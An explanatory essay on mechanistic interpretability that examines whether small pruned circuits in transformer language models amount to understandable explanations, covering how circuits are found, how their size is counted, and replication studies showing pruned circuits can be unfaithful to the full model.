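# Whether a sparse subgraph of a neural network is an understandable explanation

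## What a sparse subgraph is, and three properties that are easily confused

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the arithmetic inside it. The network's builders choose the general form of that arithmetic and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of constants in the arithmetic, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. A whole network is too large to study at once, so researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour, such as choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, and look for the small part of the network that produces it. They draw this part as a graph and call it a circuit. If the graph is small, they often count the behaviour as explained.

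Whether a sparse subgraph is an understandable explanation depends on what an explanation should let someone do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. This definition doesn't limit how large an explanation can be. A small subgraph may help a person do these things, but someone still has to show that it does.

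### Drawing a transformer as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). It starts with one vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and every layer adds further vectors to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and each layer takes its input from it and adds its output back.

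Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each position so far, turns the matches into weights, and copies across a weighted mix of the "values" at those positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, passes each through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries in the longer list are the MLP's neurons. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

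$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the sum of that layer's heads. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Every component's output is added to a shared total, so a component can affect any component in any later layer. In the graph, each component is a node, with an edge to every later component that could take in its output. A modest model with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, has 156 nodes and about 11,300 edges, counting one edge per connected pair and ignoring the input and output.

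Other choices of node give very different counts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses the smallest nodes available. Each node is a single neuron, or a single coordinate that a component takes from the residual stream, adds to it or uses inside attention, and each edge is one nonzero entry in a weight matrix. One neuron with one input and one output counts as three nodes and two edges, whereas in the 156-node drawing the same neuron would be a small part of one node. A circuit's node count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the nodes are.

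When a neural network is drawn as a graph, a circuit is a subgraph of it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out the circuits programme for image networks, defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them. Some circuits cover a task, which researchers represent by a collection of inputs. Others, such as attribution graphs, cover a single prompt. An attribution graph shows how features contributed to one output.

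To find out whether a node matters, researchers ablate it. They replace its value with zero, with its average, or with the value it takes on some other input, let the rest of the computation run as usual, and see what changes. If $M$ is a score for the behaviour, the effect of a set of nodes $S$ on an input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model and $\tilde h_S$ is the stand-in value. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give a simple case. Run the model on "The teacher", but give one neuron the value it takes on "The teachers". If the score of "are" rises sharply against that of "is", the neuron has a strong influence on the choice of verb. Pruning applies the same idea across the graph, removing whatever it can while performance on the task stays close to a target.

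### Units with several meanings

The obvious nodes, such as neurons, are often bad ones to explain because a single node can do several jobs. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs, rather than to some subtle feature they share. Such a node is called polysemantic, and attention heads can be polysemantic too. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one connection is effectively 25 connections that can't be considered separately. A subgraph may therefore contain many more relations than edges.

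The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A 500-dimensional space can hold only 500 directions at exact right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along these directions interfere slightly, which the network can tolerate as long as few are active at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

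If the meaningful things are directions and not neurons, a better graph would have directions as its nodes. A feature, in this sense, is a direction in a model's activations (the values inside it as it runs) that is meant to stand for one thing. The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

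$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_2 + \cdots + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a feature direction, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the error, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Marks and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. Training penalised poor reconstruction and total feature activity, so most $f_i$ were zero on any given input. The error was still 1 to 15% of the variance, and they kept it in their graphs as extra nodes without a description.

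"Sparse" means different things for autoencoders, models and circuits. A sparse autoencoder has few features active at a time, a weight-sparse model has few nonzero weights, and a sparse circuit has few nodes or edges. When Sharkey and colleagues write that "Sparsity is not a good proxy for interpretability", they mean sparse activity. An autoencoder trained to be very sparse may learn a feature for words beginning with "e" that doesn't activate on "elephant", because a separate elephant feature already covers that word. A similar concern clearly applies to circuits, but the warning about sparse activity is not evidence about them.

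### The three properties, and faithfulness

From here on, sparsity means having few nodes or edges relative to the full graph. A program can measure it without any information about what the network is for.

A circuit has interpretable units if each remaining node has a short description that correctly predicts when the node is active and what it does. It gives an intelligible algorithm if its nodes and edges together form a procedure that a reader can state, follow and use to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. Both properties depend on the reader as well as the graph, which is one reason papers report them less often than edge counts.

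Faithfulness is a condition on any explanation, large or small: how far the circuit reflects what the full model computes. Much of the literature uses the word more narrowly, for a score. Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average and measure

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(C)$ is performance with only the circuit running, $m(M)$ that of the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ performance with everything ablated. One of their circuits shows how far readability and this score can drift apart. It handles agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like does", and it reads well: some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others carry that information to the end of the clause. To keep the number of nodes small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues set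 a high threshold for inclusion. The result had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. The story may be right as far as it goes, but most of the performance comes from somewhere else.

A high score is not conclusive either. A small circuit can reproduce a prediction even when removing that circuit leaves much of the predicted word's probability intact, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports for some prompts. Barez and colleagues criticize a "faithfulness–understandability gap" in the field, where researchers show that people find an explanation informative but pay less attention to whether it is true of the model.

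### Why few edges looks like understanding

The case for small circuits starts from the limits on how much a person can check and remember. Someone given 11,300 edges will check only a sample, but someone given a dozen can look at every one and keep most of them in mind while tracing an input through. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a person who fully understands a model should be able to take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. People can disagree about what counts as reasonable, but the limits of human cognition keep that disagreement within several orders of magnitude.

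The strongest argument that a circuit with few edges can be understood starts by holding every node outside the circuit at its average, so that none of them carries information about the particular input. If the model still does the task, whatever distinguishes one input from another must be inside the circuit. The circuit has only twelve nodes, so a person can examine all of them. Gao and colleagues add a reason to expect that the twelve will also make sense, at least in models trained to have few nonzero weights, because training has less scope to spread one concept across many neurons when each neuron has only a few connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) provides some support for this. It reports short descriptions that held up on new text for a larger share of the weights in sparse transformers than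 in dense ones, though the share in sparse transformers was still only 12 to 31%.

The inference omits the step from being able to examine a part to knowing what its value stands for. A clerk could work through a twelve-node circuit by hand and get the model's output right every time, yet be unable to say anything about a new input until the arithmetic was finished.

Edge count and clarity of units can vary separately, as four invented cases show.

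| Edges | Units | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Clear | A node active after "Dear" has one edge to a node that raises the score of names and titles. |
| Few | Opaque | Six nodes with seven edges get "a" or "an" right, but each is also active on dates, French verbs and computer code, and nobody can say what its value means here. |
| Many | Clear | Four hundred nodes, each active on one named city, each have an edge to a node for that city's country. |
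| Many | Opaque | Two thousand neurons with 90,000 edges complete sentences in contracts, and no description of any neuron survives a second batch of text. |

The city graph is large, but a reader can understand it at once because one sentence describes all its edges. Human memory limits how many separate facts a person can hold, and a graph with many edges can contain few of them. Real networks have similar regularities. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied come in families whose members respond to the same curve at different angles, so understanding one makes the others easier to understand.

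A small graph can be hard to understand even when each of its nodes is easy to understand. For example, a graph that classifies product reviews as favourable or unfavourable might have nine nodes, with labels such as "praise", "negation", "sarcasm" and "comparison with a rival". Suppose every label passes every test, but each node strengthens or damps three others by amounts that depend on how active both nodes are. A reader who knows all nine labels still could not predict how the graph would classify "not as bad as the last one" without calculating the result. This problem is more familiar in larger models. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) observes that a very large number of simple rules would stop a person from working out a model's decision by thought alone.

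Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat this as a gap between the roles of components and the organisation of those roles, and illustrate it with an example from neuroscience. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region in each half of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. Both regions therefore have a role, but knowing this does not establish whether each half sustains the activity by itself, whether the two keep redundant copies, or whether they depend on each other. To find out, experimenters had to silence one side and then both. When they silenced one side, the activity was disrupted but recovered soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The results suggested that the two halves are partly redundant and that either can restore the other,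 which the experimenters could not have learned from a description of one half, however good.

### Explaining the parts and simulating the whole

Lipton drew a related distinction in 2016. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree means "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". It is simulatable if a person can contemplate the entire model at once. A model can easily have one property without the other. Lipton suggests that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees, despite their readable parts, could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

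Decomposability is close to having interpretable units. Lipton cautions that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has indicators for old age, infancy or weak immunity. An explanation of one part can therefore hold only when the others are present, and the description of a node in a circuit might fail in the same way once pruning has removed its neighbours.

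Simulatability is harder to classify. Models are usually made simulatable by making them sparse, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still does this for standard decision trees by limiting their depth. But being able to step through a calculation, as the clerk does, is not enough to make an algorithm intelligible. For the same reason, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) seems wrong to say that a simulatable model is always decomposable. The six-node circuit for "a" and "an" is easy to compute by hand, but nobody can explain any of its parts. Lipton also allows size to mean either the total number of nodes or the work needed for one prediction. These can differ widely, since the city graph has hundreds of edges but a given prompt may use only one.

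The term "algorithmic transparency" can be confusing because this older literature uses it in two ways. Lipton uses it for properties of the training algorithm, for instance whether it provably converges to a unique solution. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* uses it for understanding the procedure by which a model reaches its output, which is much closer to an intelligible algorithm.

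Gao and colleagues show how these properties are confused in practice and how to distinguish them. Their main quantitative measure of interpretability is the average number of edges in a circuit across 20 simple tasks in Python code. But they also write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability", and they read three of the circuits by hand, which took about a researcher-day each. They chose those three because they seemed simple. Their readings are good evidence that a small circuit can be understood, but not of how often a randomly chosen small circuit could be.

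## How pruning produces a small subgraph, and what its size depends on

To find small circuits, Gao and colleagues first train a language model in which almost every weight is zero. Then, for each task, they search that model for the smallest set of nodes that can still do the task. The circuit size they report depends partly on the behaviour and partly on how they trained the model, how hard they searched and what they counted.

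### Training with most weights at zero

The model is a fairly ordinary transformer, in most experiments with eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, and it learns to predict the next token of Python code. The unusual part comes after each training step. The optimiser updates all the weights as normal, giving a matrix $W'$, and the training program then keeps only the $k$ entries furthest from zero:

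$$W_{ij} = \begin{cases} W'_{ij} & \text{if } |W'_{ij}| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest in } W' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries nonzero. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if it grows large enough to displace another. Training starts with a dense model, and the fraction of nonzero weights falls over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left. According to *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's account of the work for general readers, the aim was for each neuron to have a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

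Making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. Gao and colleagues found that longer training lowers the prediction loss but generally makes the circuits larger. Two models can therefore have circuits of different sizes for the same task because they were trained differently. The method also takes far more computation than dense training, and Barez and colleagues list instability and scalability as its main limitations.

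### Searching for the smallest set of nodes

To prune the model for a task, Gao and colleagues attach a switch $m_i$ to each node $i$. When the switch is on, the node has its usual value $x_i$. When it is off, the node stays at $\bar x_i$, its average over the pretraining data, for every input and at every token position:

$$\tilde x_i = m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar x_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

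There are far too many combinations of switches to try, so the program learns which to turn on. It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the numbers $\tau_i$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The task loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right token, averaged over examples. The sum is the number of nodes still on, and $\lambda$ sets how much the loss may rise to remove one more node. A small change in $\tau_i$ usually doesn't flip the switch, so the switch's slope is usually zero and gradient descent can't use it. The program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

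After this, the program adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15. If every example had that loss, the model would give the right token a probability of about 86%, while a probability of 50% would mean a loss of 0.69. Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the circuit's output scores. They write that they are unsure whether this is principled in general.

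Finding a small circuit takes many attempts. For each combination of model and task, an automatic tuner runs 256 pruning jobs with different settings, and the early results are generally much worse than the late ones. Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the task loss and keeps the top ones, but it gave much larger circuits at every target loss. Even the circuits from the tuned pruning jobs contained a few nodes that a person could remove with almost no effect. A reported size is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit.

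The search penalises nodes, although circuit size is mainly measured in edges. Gao and colleagues prune nodes because it is computationally simpler, but they write that pruning edges directly would be ideal. Because only nodes are pruned, an edge between two surviving nodes stays in the circuit even if the task can be done without it.

### Twenty tasks and a sixteenfold difference

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand. In each, the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code.

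| What the choice depends on | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Quotes and brackets | Close a string with the type of quote that opened it; close one list or two; choose the punctuation for a dictionary or a list; tell whether a printed string contains variables |
| Variables | Tell whether a variable is a set or a string (one version with changing names, one with a fixed name); copy a variable's name when setting up a class; swap two variables |
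| The kind of statement | `for` or `while`; `else` or `elif`; an `if` inside or outside a one-line conditional expression; `lambda` or `def`; comparison or assignment (two versions); `with` or an ordinary assignment when loading a file; `enumerate` or `range` |
| Layout and arguments | Indent after a `for` loop; indent after `while True` or `return True`; open a file for reading or writing, judging by its name; give a function's argument a default value or not |

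They summarise the edge counts $e_1, \dots, e_{20}$ by their geometric mean:

$$\left(e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_{20}\right)^{1/20}$$

Taking the geometric mean of circuit sizes prevents one very large circuit from dominating the result. Two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have an ordinary mean of 505 edges but a geometric mean of 100. Halving the size of either circuit lowers the geometric mean by the same amount.

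To measure the effect of sparse training, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller across a range of target losses.

An edge is a single weight in both models, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the sparse model could have fewer edges because it uses fewer nodes, because it has fewer weights between the same number of nodes, or both, and the ratio doesn't separate these differences. Suppose ten nodes feed ten others. A dense matrix gives them 100 edges. If only a tenth of the entries are nonzero, they have about 10 edges, but all twenty nodes remain. A reader then has fewer connections to check but just as many nodes to describe. OpenAI nevertheless plots the size of the pruned circuit as "interpretability", without the paper's warning that size is only a proxy for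 it.

### What one edge contains

The edges counted in other circuit papers are often quite different from single weights. The difference can be large, as in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that many circuit studies use. It has the same shape as the 156-node model described earlier, with 12 heads in each layer. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide, and each head works with 768 / 12 = 64 numbers at each position.

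Consider an edge from the output of head A to the value input of a later head B, ignoring normalisation. Head A gathers a vector $r$ of 64 numbers from the positions it attends to. Its output matrix $W_O^A$ turns these into 768 numbers and adds them to the stream. Head B multiplies the stream by its value matrix $W_V^B$ to get 64 numbers of its own. The part of B's value that comes from A is

$$v = \underbrace{W_V^B}_{64 \times 768}\;\underbrace{W_O^A}_{768 \times 64}\; r$$

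The product of the two matrices is a 64 by 64 matrix, so this edge consists of 4,096 numbers. An edge to all of head B would also cover its query and key inputs, for a total of 12,288 numbers.

Gao and colleagues would instead count the nonzero weights in the two original matrices. If none were zero, the connection from A to B's value input would have 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 edges. The circuit they found for closing a string has nine edges, and so nine weights, whereas nine head-to-head edges contain 36,864 numbers.

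The word "edge" can have two meanings even within one paper. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models with a penalty on the number of links between tokens. One kind of edge is a link from one token position to another inside a head, and the fine-tuned GPT-2 used 0.22% of these. The other is a connection between heads and MLPs in a task circuit, and the fine-tuned models needed up to 100 times fewer of those. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), an edge is a coefficient in a linear regression that approximates how one autoencoder feature affects another node. Setting the coefficient to zero removes the dependence from the regression but does not change the language model.

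The percentage of a model that a circuit keeps doesn't show whether the circuit is small enough for a person to read. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) reports circuits in speech models that often keep single-digit percentages of the weights or edges, and presents this as evidence that a small subset of the computation can explain the task. That is reasonable if "explain" means reproducing the result. But 3% of a model with 100 million weights is 3 million weights, too many for anyone to read.

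Sizes are easier to compare when the method and the type of node stay the same. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted three kinds of graph from the same models, which were trained to predict steps in short formal proofs. The most compact kind contained only attention outputs and MLP neurons, while the other two could also include the parts that read from and write to the residual stream. They then ranked several training conditions by graph size. For the compact graphs, the ranking was the same when they repeated the extraction. For the other two kinds, it was the same whether they drew a head's query and key as one node or two. The ranking of conditions can therefore stay the same under some changes of convention, even though the counts themselves depend on the convention.

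### Neurons, MLP outputs and autoencoder features

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of node matters within a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used the subject-verb agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues, which pair singular and plural phrases. The score is how much more strongly the model favours the right verb form than the wrong one. They estimated every node's effect on this score from 300 pairs, kept the $k$ nodes with the largest effects, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

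They judged each circuit by two numbers. Faithfulness is the same score that Marks and colleagues use, with everything outside the circuit at its average. Completeness comes from the opposite experiment, in which the circuit's own nodes stay at their average and the rest of the model runs:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit. Despite the name, a low completeness score is good. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model favours the right verb by 4 points, and by 0 points when every node is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 points, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 0.4 points, the circuit's completeness is 0.1. A completeness of 0.6 would mean that other parts of the model can do much of the task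 without the circuit.

Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, even though only one matrix multiplication separates the two. Activations are the values of the MLP's neurons after the nonlinear function, and outputs are the coordinates of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The proposed explanation is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so training tends to align useful quantities with individual neurons, while nothing similar favours individual output coordinates. A gap of about the same size appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google.

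Circuit size also depended on how the nodes were ranked. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which averages a node's estimated effect over several steps between its values on the two versions of a sentence. With this method, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The researchers then ranked the same neurons in the same model with RelP, which holds the model's nonlinear parts fixed at their current values and calculates all the effects in one backward pass. About 200 neurons now gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neurons matched the autoencoder features.

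This result removes a common argument for autoencoder features, that neurons can't give equally sparse circuits. Neurons may also have an advantage because they are parts of the original model and need no error nodes, while autoencoder features may have one because their training is meant to give each a single meaning. Equal circuit size doesn't show which kind of node is clearer, so someone has to describe the nodes and test the descriptions to find out.

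Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It also has many edges. When they pruned the connections between the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. They count a neuron at two token positions as two nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues would count it as one.

### What papers with smaller circuits test

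Several newer papers report even smaller circuits, and some also examine what the nodes mean. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix $W$ from an existing dense model as the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$, which avoids training a sparse model from scratch. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that takes input from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. The number of edges in a circuit is the number of nonzero entries in its units.

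Most of their tests concern circuit size and two measures close to those of Arora and colleagues: how much of the task score the chosen units keep when they run alone, and how much the score falls without them. In one test on a greater-than task, 12,303 edges were enough to keep the full score. A transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates part of the model, needed 184,320, about 15 times as many. But an average unit in this decomposition has 768 edges, while a transcoder feature connected to every input and output has 3,840. The circuits would therefore have about 16 and 48 units, only a threefold difference. The decomposition in this test was also a slightly less accurate copy of the original model than the one in the paper's main comparison.

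Yan and colleagues also tried two ways of writing the matrix as a product of dense matrices. Both products equalled the original matrix up to rounding, so the model's computation didn't change, but the resulting circuits needed more edges than those from the sparse version.

Besides size and faithfulness, Yan and colleagues examined, on a small scale, what individual units represent. They chose six high-ranking units from the greater-than circuit and collected the 20 passages that activated each one most, from a sample of 2,048 tokens. GPT-5.5 then wrote a short label for each unit. Four labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements, which suits the task, and the other two were punctuation and "species/name". This is weak evidence about what the units mean, because nobody tested whether the labels predicted activity on new text. The sample was also narrow. Many of the quoted passages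 are about lobsters, which may explain the "species/name" label.

They also used one unit to edit the model, making it favour "down" over "left" slightly more strongly after "The opposite of up is", with very little effect on seven unrelated prompts. In another experiment, ablating a single unit sharply changed one attention head's attention pattern. These experiments show that individual units can have specific effects, but none tests whether a reader can use a whole circuit to predict what the model will do. The paper's limitations section states that "Efficient extraction is not complete understanding".

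Draye and colleagues offer a different kind of check. On a letter-copying task, the heads that survived in their sparse model had each token attend to an earlier one at a fixed distance, a pattern other researchers had already linked to copying.

*Sparse Transformer* tests its neurons more systematically. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons, drawn at random from the whole model, using the passages that activated it most. It then used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active on 20 new passages. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. This gives a good idea of how clear a typical neuron is, but it doesn't directly measure the neurons in any particular circuit. Only eight neurons per layer can be active at each token, and a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. Each circuit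 covers only one prompt, which makes it easier to keep small than a circuit for a whole task.

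## Checking that the small subgraph is what the model uses

A circuit with a dozen nodes can do a task even if the full model does it another way. Pruning tests only whether the remaining nodes reach the target loss, and there are many sets to choose from. The 156-node graph of GPT-2 small has $2^{156}$ subsets, or about $9 \times 10^{46}$, and a graph of single neurons has far more.

Removed nodes can also cancel one another. Suppose three nodes affect how much higher a model scores "she" than "he" after a woman's name. Node K adds 1 point, node A adds 5 and node B subtracts 5, for a total of 1. If a pruning program removes A and B together, the total is still 1, so both look irrelevant, even though removing A alone would change the total to −4. A program that optimizes only for a high score could instead remove only B. This would raise the total to 6, and the circuit would do the task better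 than the full model.

### Four failures in a replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for such failures by repeating the experiments of Gao and colleagues with smaller models. These were two-layer transformers trained on simple English stories. One was dense, and the other three had between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero. Drori pruned them for three tasks:

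- Pronouns: continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", or the same sentence about mia with "she".
- Indirect objects: end "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", which matches the first name.
- Punctuation: choose a question mark or a full stop.

Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. For example, one node in the indirect-object circuit was positive when the first name was female and negative when it was male, and it lowered the score of "him".

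Drori then made the pronoun task nonsensical by changing the right answer to "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning still found a circuit with a loss below 0.05, or more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task. Drori finds the difference somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few. The model probably does represent the gender of names, so part of the nonsense circuit may be real. But training on stories wouldn't teach a model to predict "when" or "is" from gender, so the pruning must have supplied that link by choosing which nodes to keep.

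The second failure was that the pruned circuit for the ordinary pronoun task did not show that the model finds the name by attending to it. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its value nodes were strongly active on names and nearly inactive on other tokens. In a seven-token prompt, the head would average one large value with six small ones, leaving about a seventh of the gender signal, which was enough for the task.

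Some nodes also changed meaning. A node's value depends on the nodes that feed it, and pruning fixes most of those at a constant.

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 (indirect objects) | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output, layer 1, node 244 (indirect objects) | At the last token, shows the gender of the first name | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
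| MLP output, layer 1, node 1455 (punctuation) | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | At the last token, doesn't distinguish questions from statements |

The fourth failure affects predictions about new inputs. All the indirect-object prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name. A circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name, which is the right rule, or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts, so it must have been using something close to the right rule.

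Drori ran the pruning 100 times on this model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The circuit reached the target loss of 0.15 in 77 runs. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they had the wrong rule. Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning set would exclude this rule, but the researcher has to think of the rule first.

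### Zero ablation and normalisation

Drori's circuits may be less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average. Zeroing usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. One commenter on Drori's post wrote that their team had generally found the opposite. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

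Zero ablation can also make a node seem to carry information that it doesn't. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that mattered for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model seems to use these neurons as a constant, and the tests give no evidence that they help it distinguish one capital from another.

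Drori checked whether the circuits contained the 20 nodes whose removal hurt the full model most. Every circuit examined omitted many of them. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere, and Drori suspects that they only keep the model's activations in their usual range. A circuit that omits them may still describe the task correctly.

Normalisation makes small circuits easier to find. Before computing its output scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Pruning shrinks the stream by removing many contributions to it. A node that adds 1 to a stream of size 10 contributes 0.1 after the division, but it contributes 0.5 if pruning shrinks the stream to size 2. A few nodes can then affect the scores as much as many nodes did in the full model.

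To prevent this, Drori used the full model's normalisation divisors in the pruned model. Circuits became much larger at the same loss. On the indirect-object task, the larger of two models now gave circuits that did better on same-gender prompts, but the smaller model's circuits did worse. Drori had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and reused them in all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference. Freezing the normalisation prevents this one problem, but it doesn't reliably make the circuit faithful.

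### What the failures count against

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results have little to do with whether training sparse models is a good idea. A better pruning method might find faithful circuits in the same models. Drori proposes developing such a method and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

Pruning can produce an ability just by selecting which parts of a network to keep. Drori had cited earlier work in which masking parts of a network with random weights gave good performance on vision tasks. A commenter asked whether this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that learn as well as the whole when trained alone. The commenter argued that anyone who searches enough random pieces of metal will find a usable screw, but that looking at a screw can still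 help someone learn its purpose. Drori replied that lottery tickets still have to be trained, whereas the weights in the cited work stayed random, and the commenter conceded the point.

Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, since the usual way of pruning them doesn't directly minimise the task loss, but asks others to check this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason for caution. Researchers often build attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can each write to several later layers. In a toy model with a known circuit, these transcoders could match the output while replacing a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations, so the explanation left out the intermediate steps.

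### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

Another commenter, whose team had seen similar failures, proposed a different test. Instead of removing everything outside the circuit at once, remove random subsets of it, or let an adversary find the subset whose removal does the most damage. If the parts outside the circuit don't matter, it shouldn't matter which of them are present. Give each part $i$ a multiplier $m_i$, from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact), and let $L(m)$ be the task loss. Ordinary pruning sets every multiplier outside the circuit $C$ to 0. The adversary looks for

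$$\max_m L(m), \qquad m_i = 1 \text{ for } i \in C, \quad 0 \le m_i \le 1 \text{ for } i \notin C$$

by adjusting the multipliers with gradient ascent. In the example with nodes A and B, it would remove A and leave B in place.

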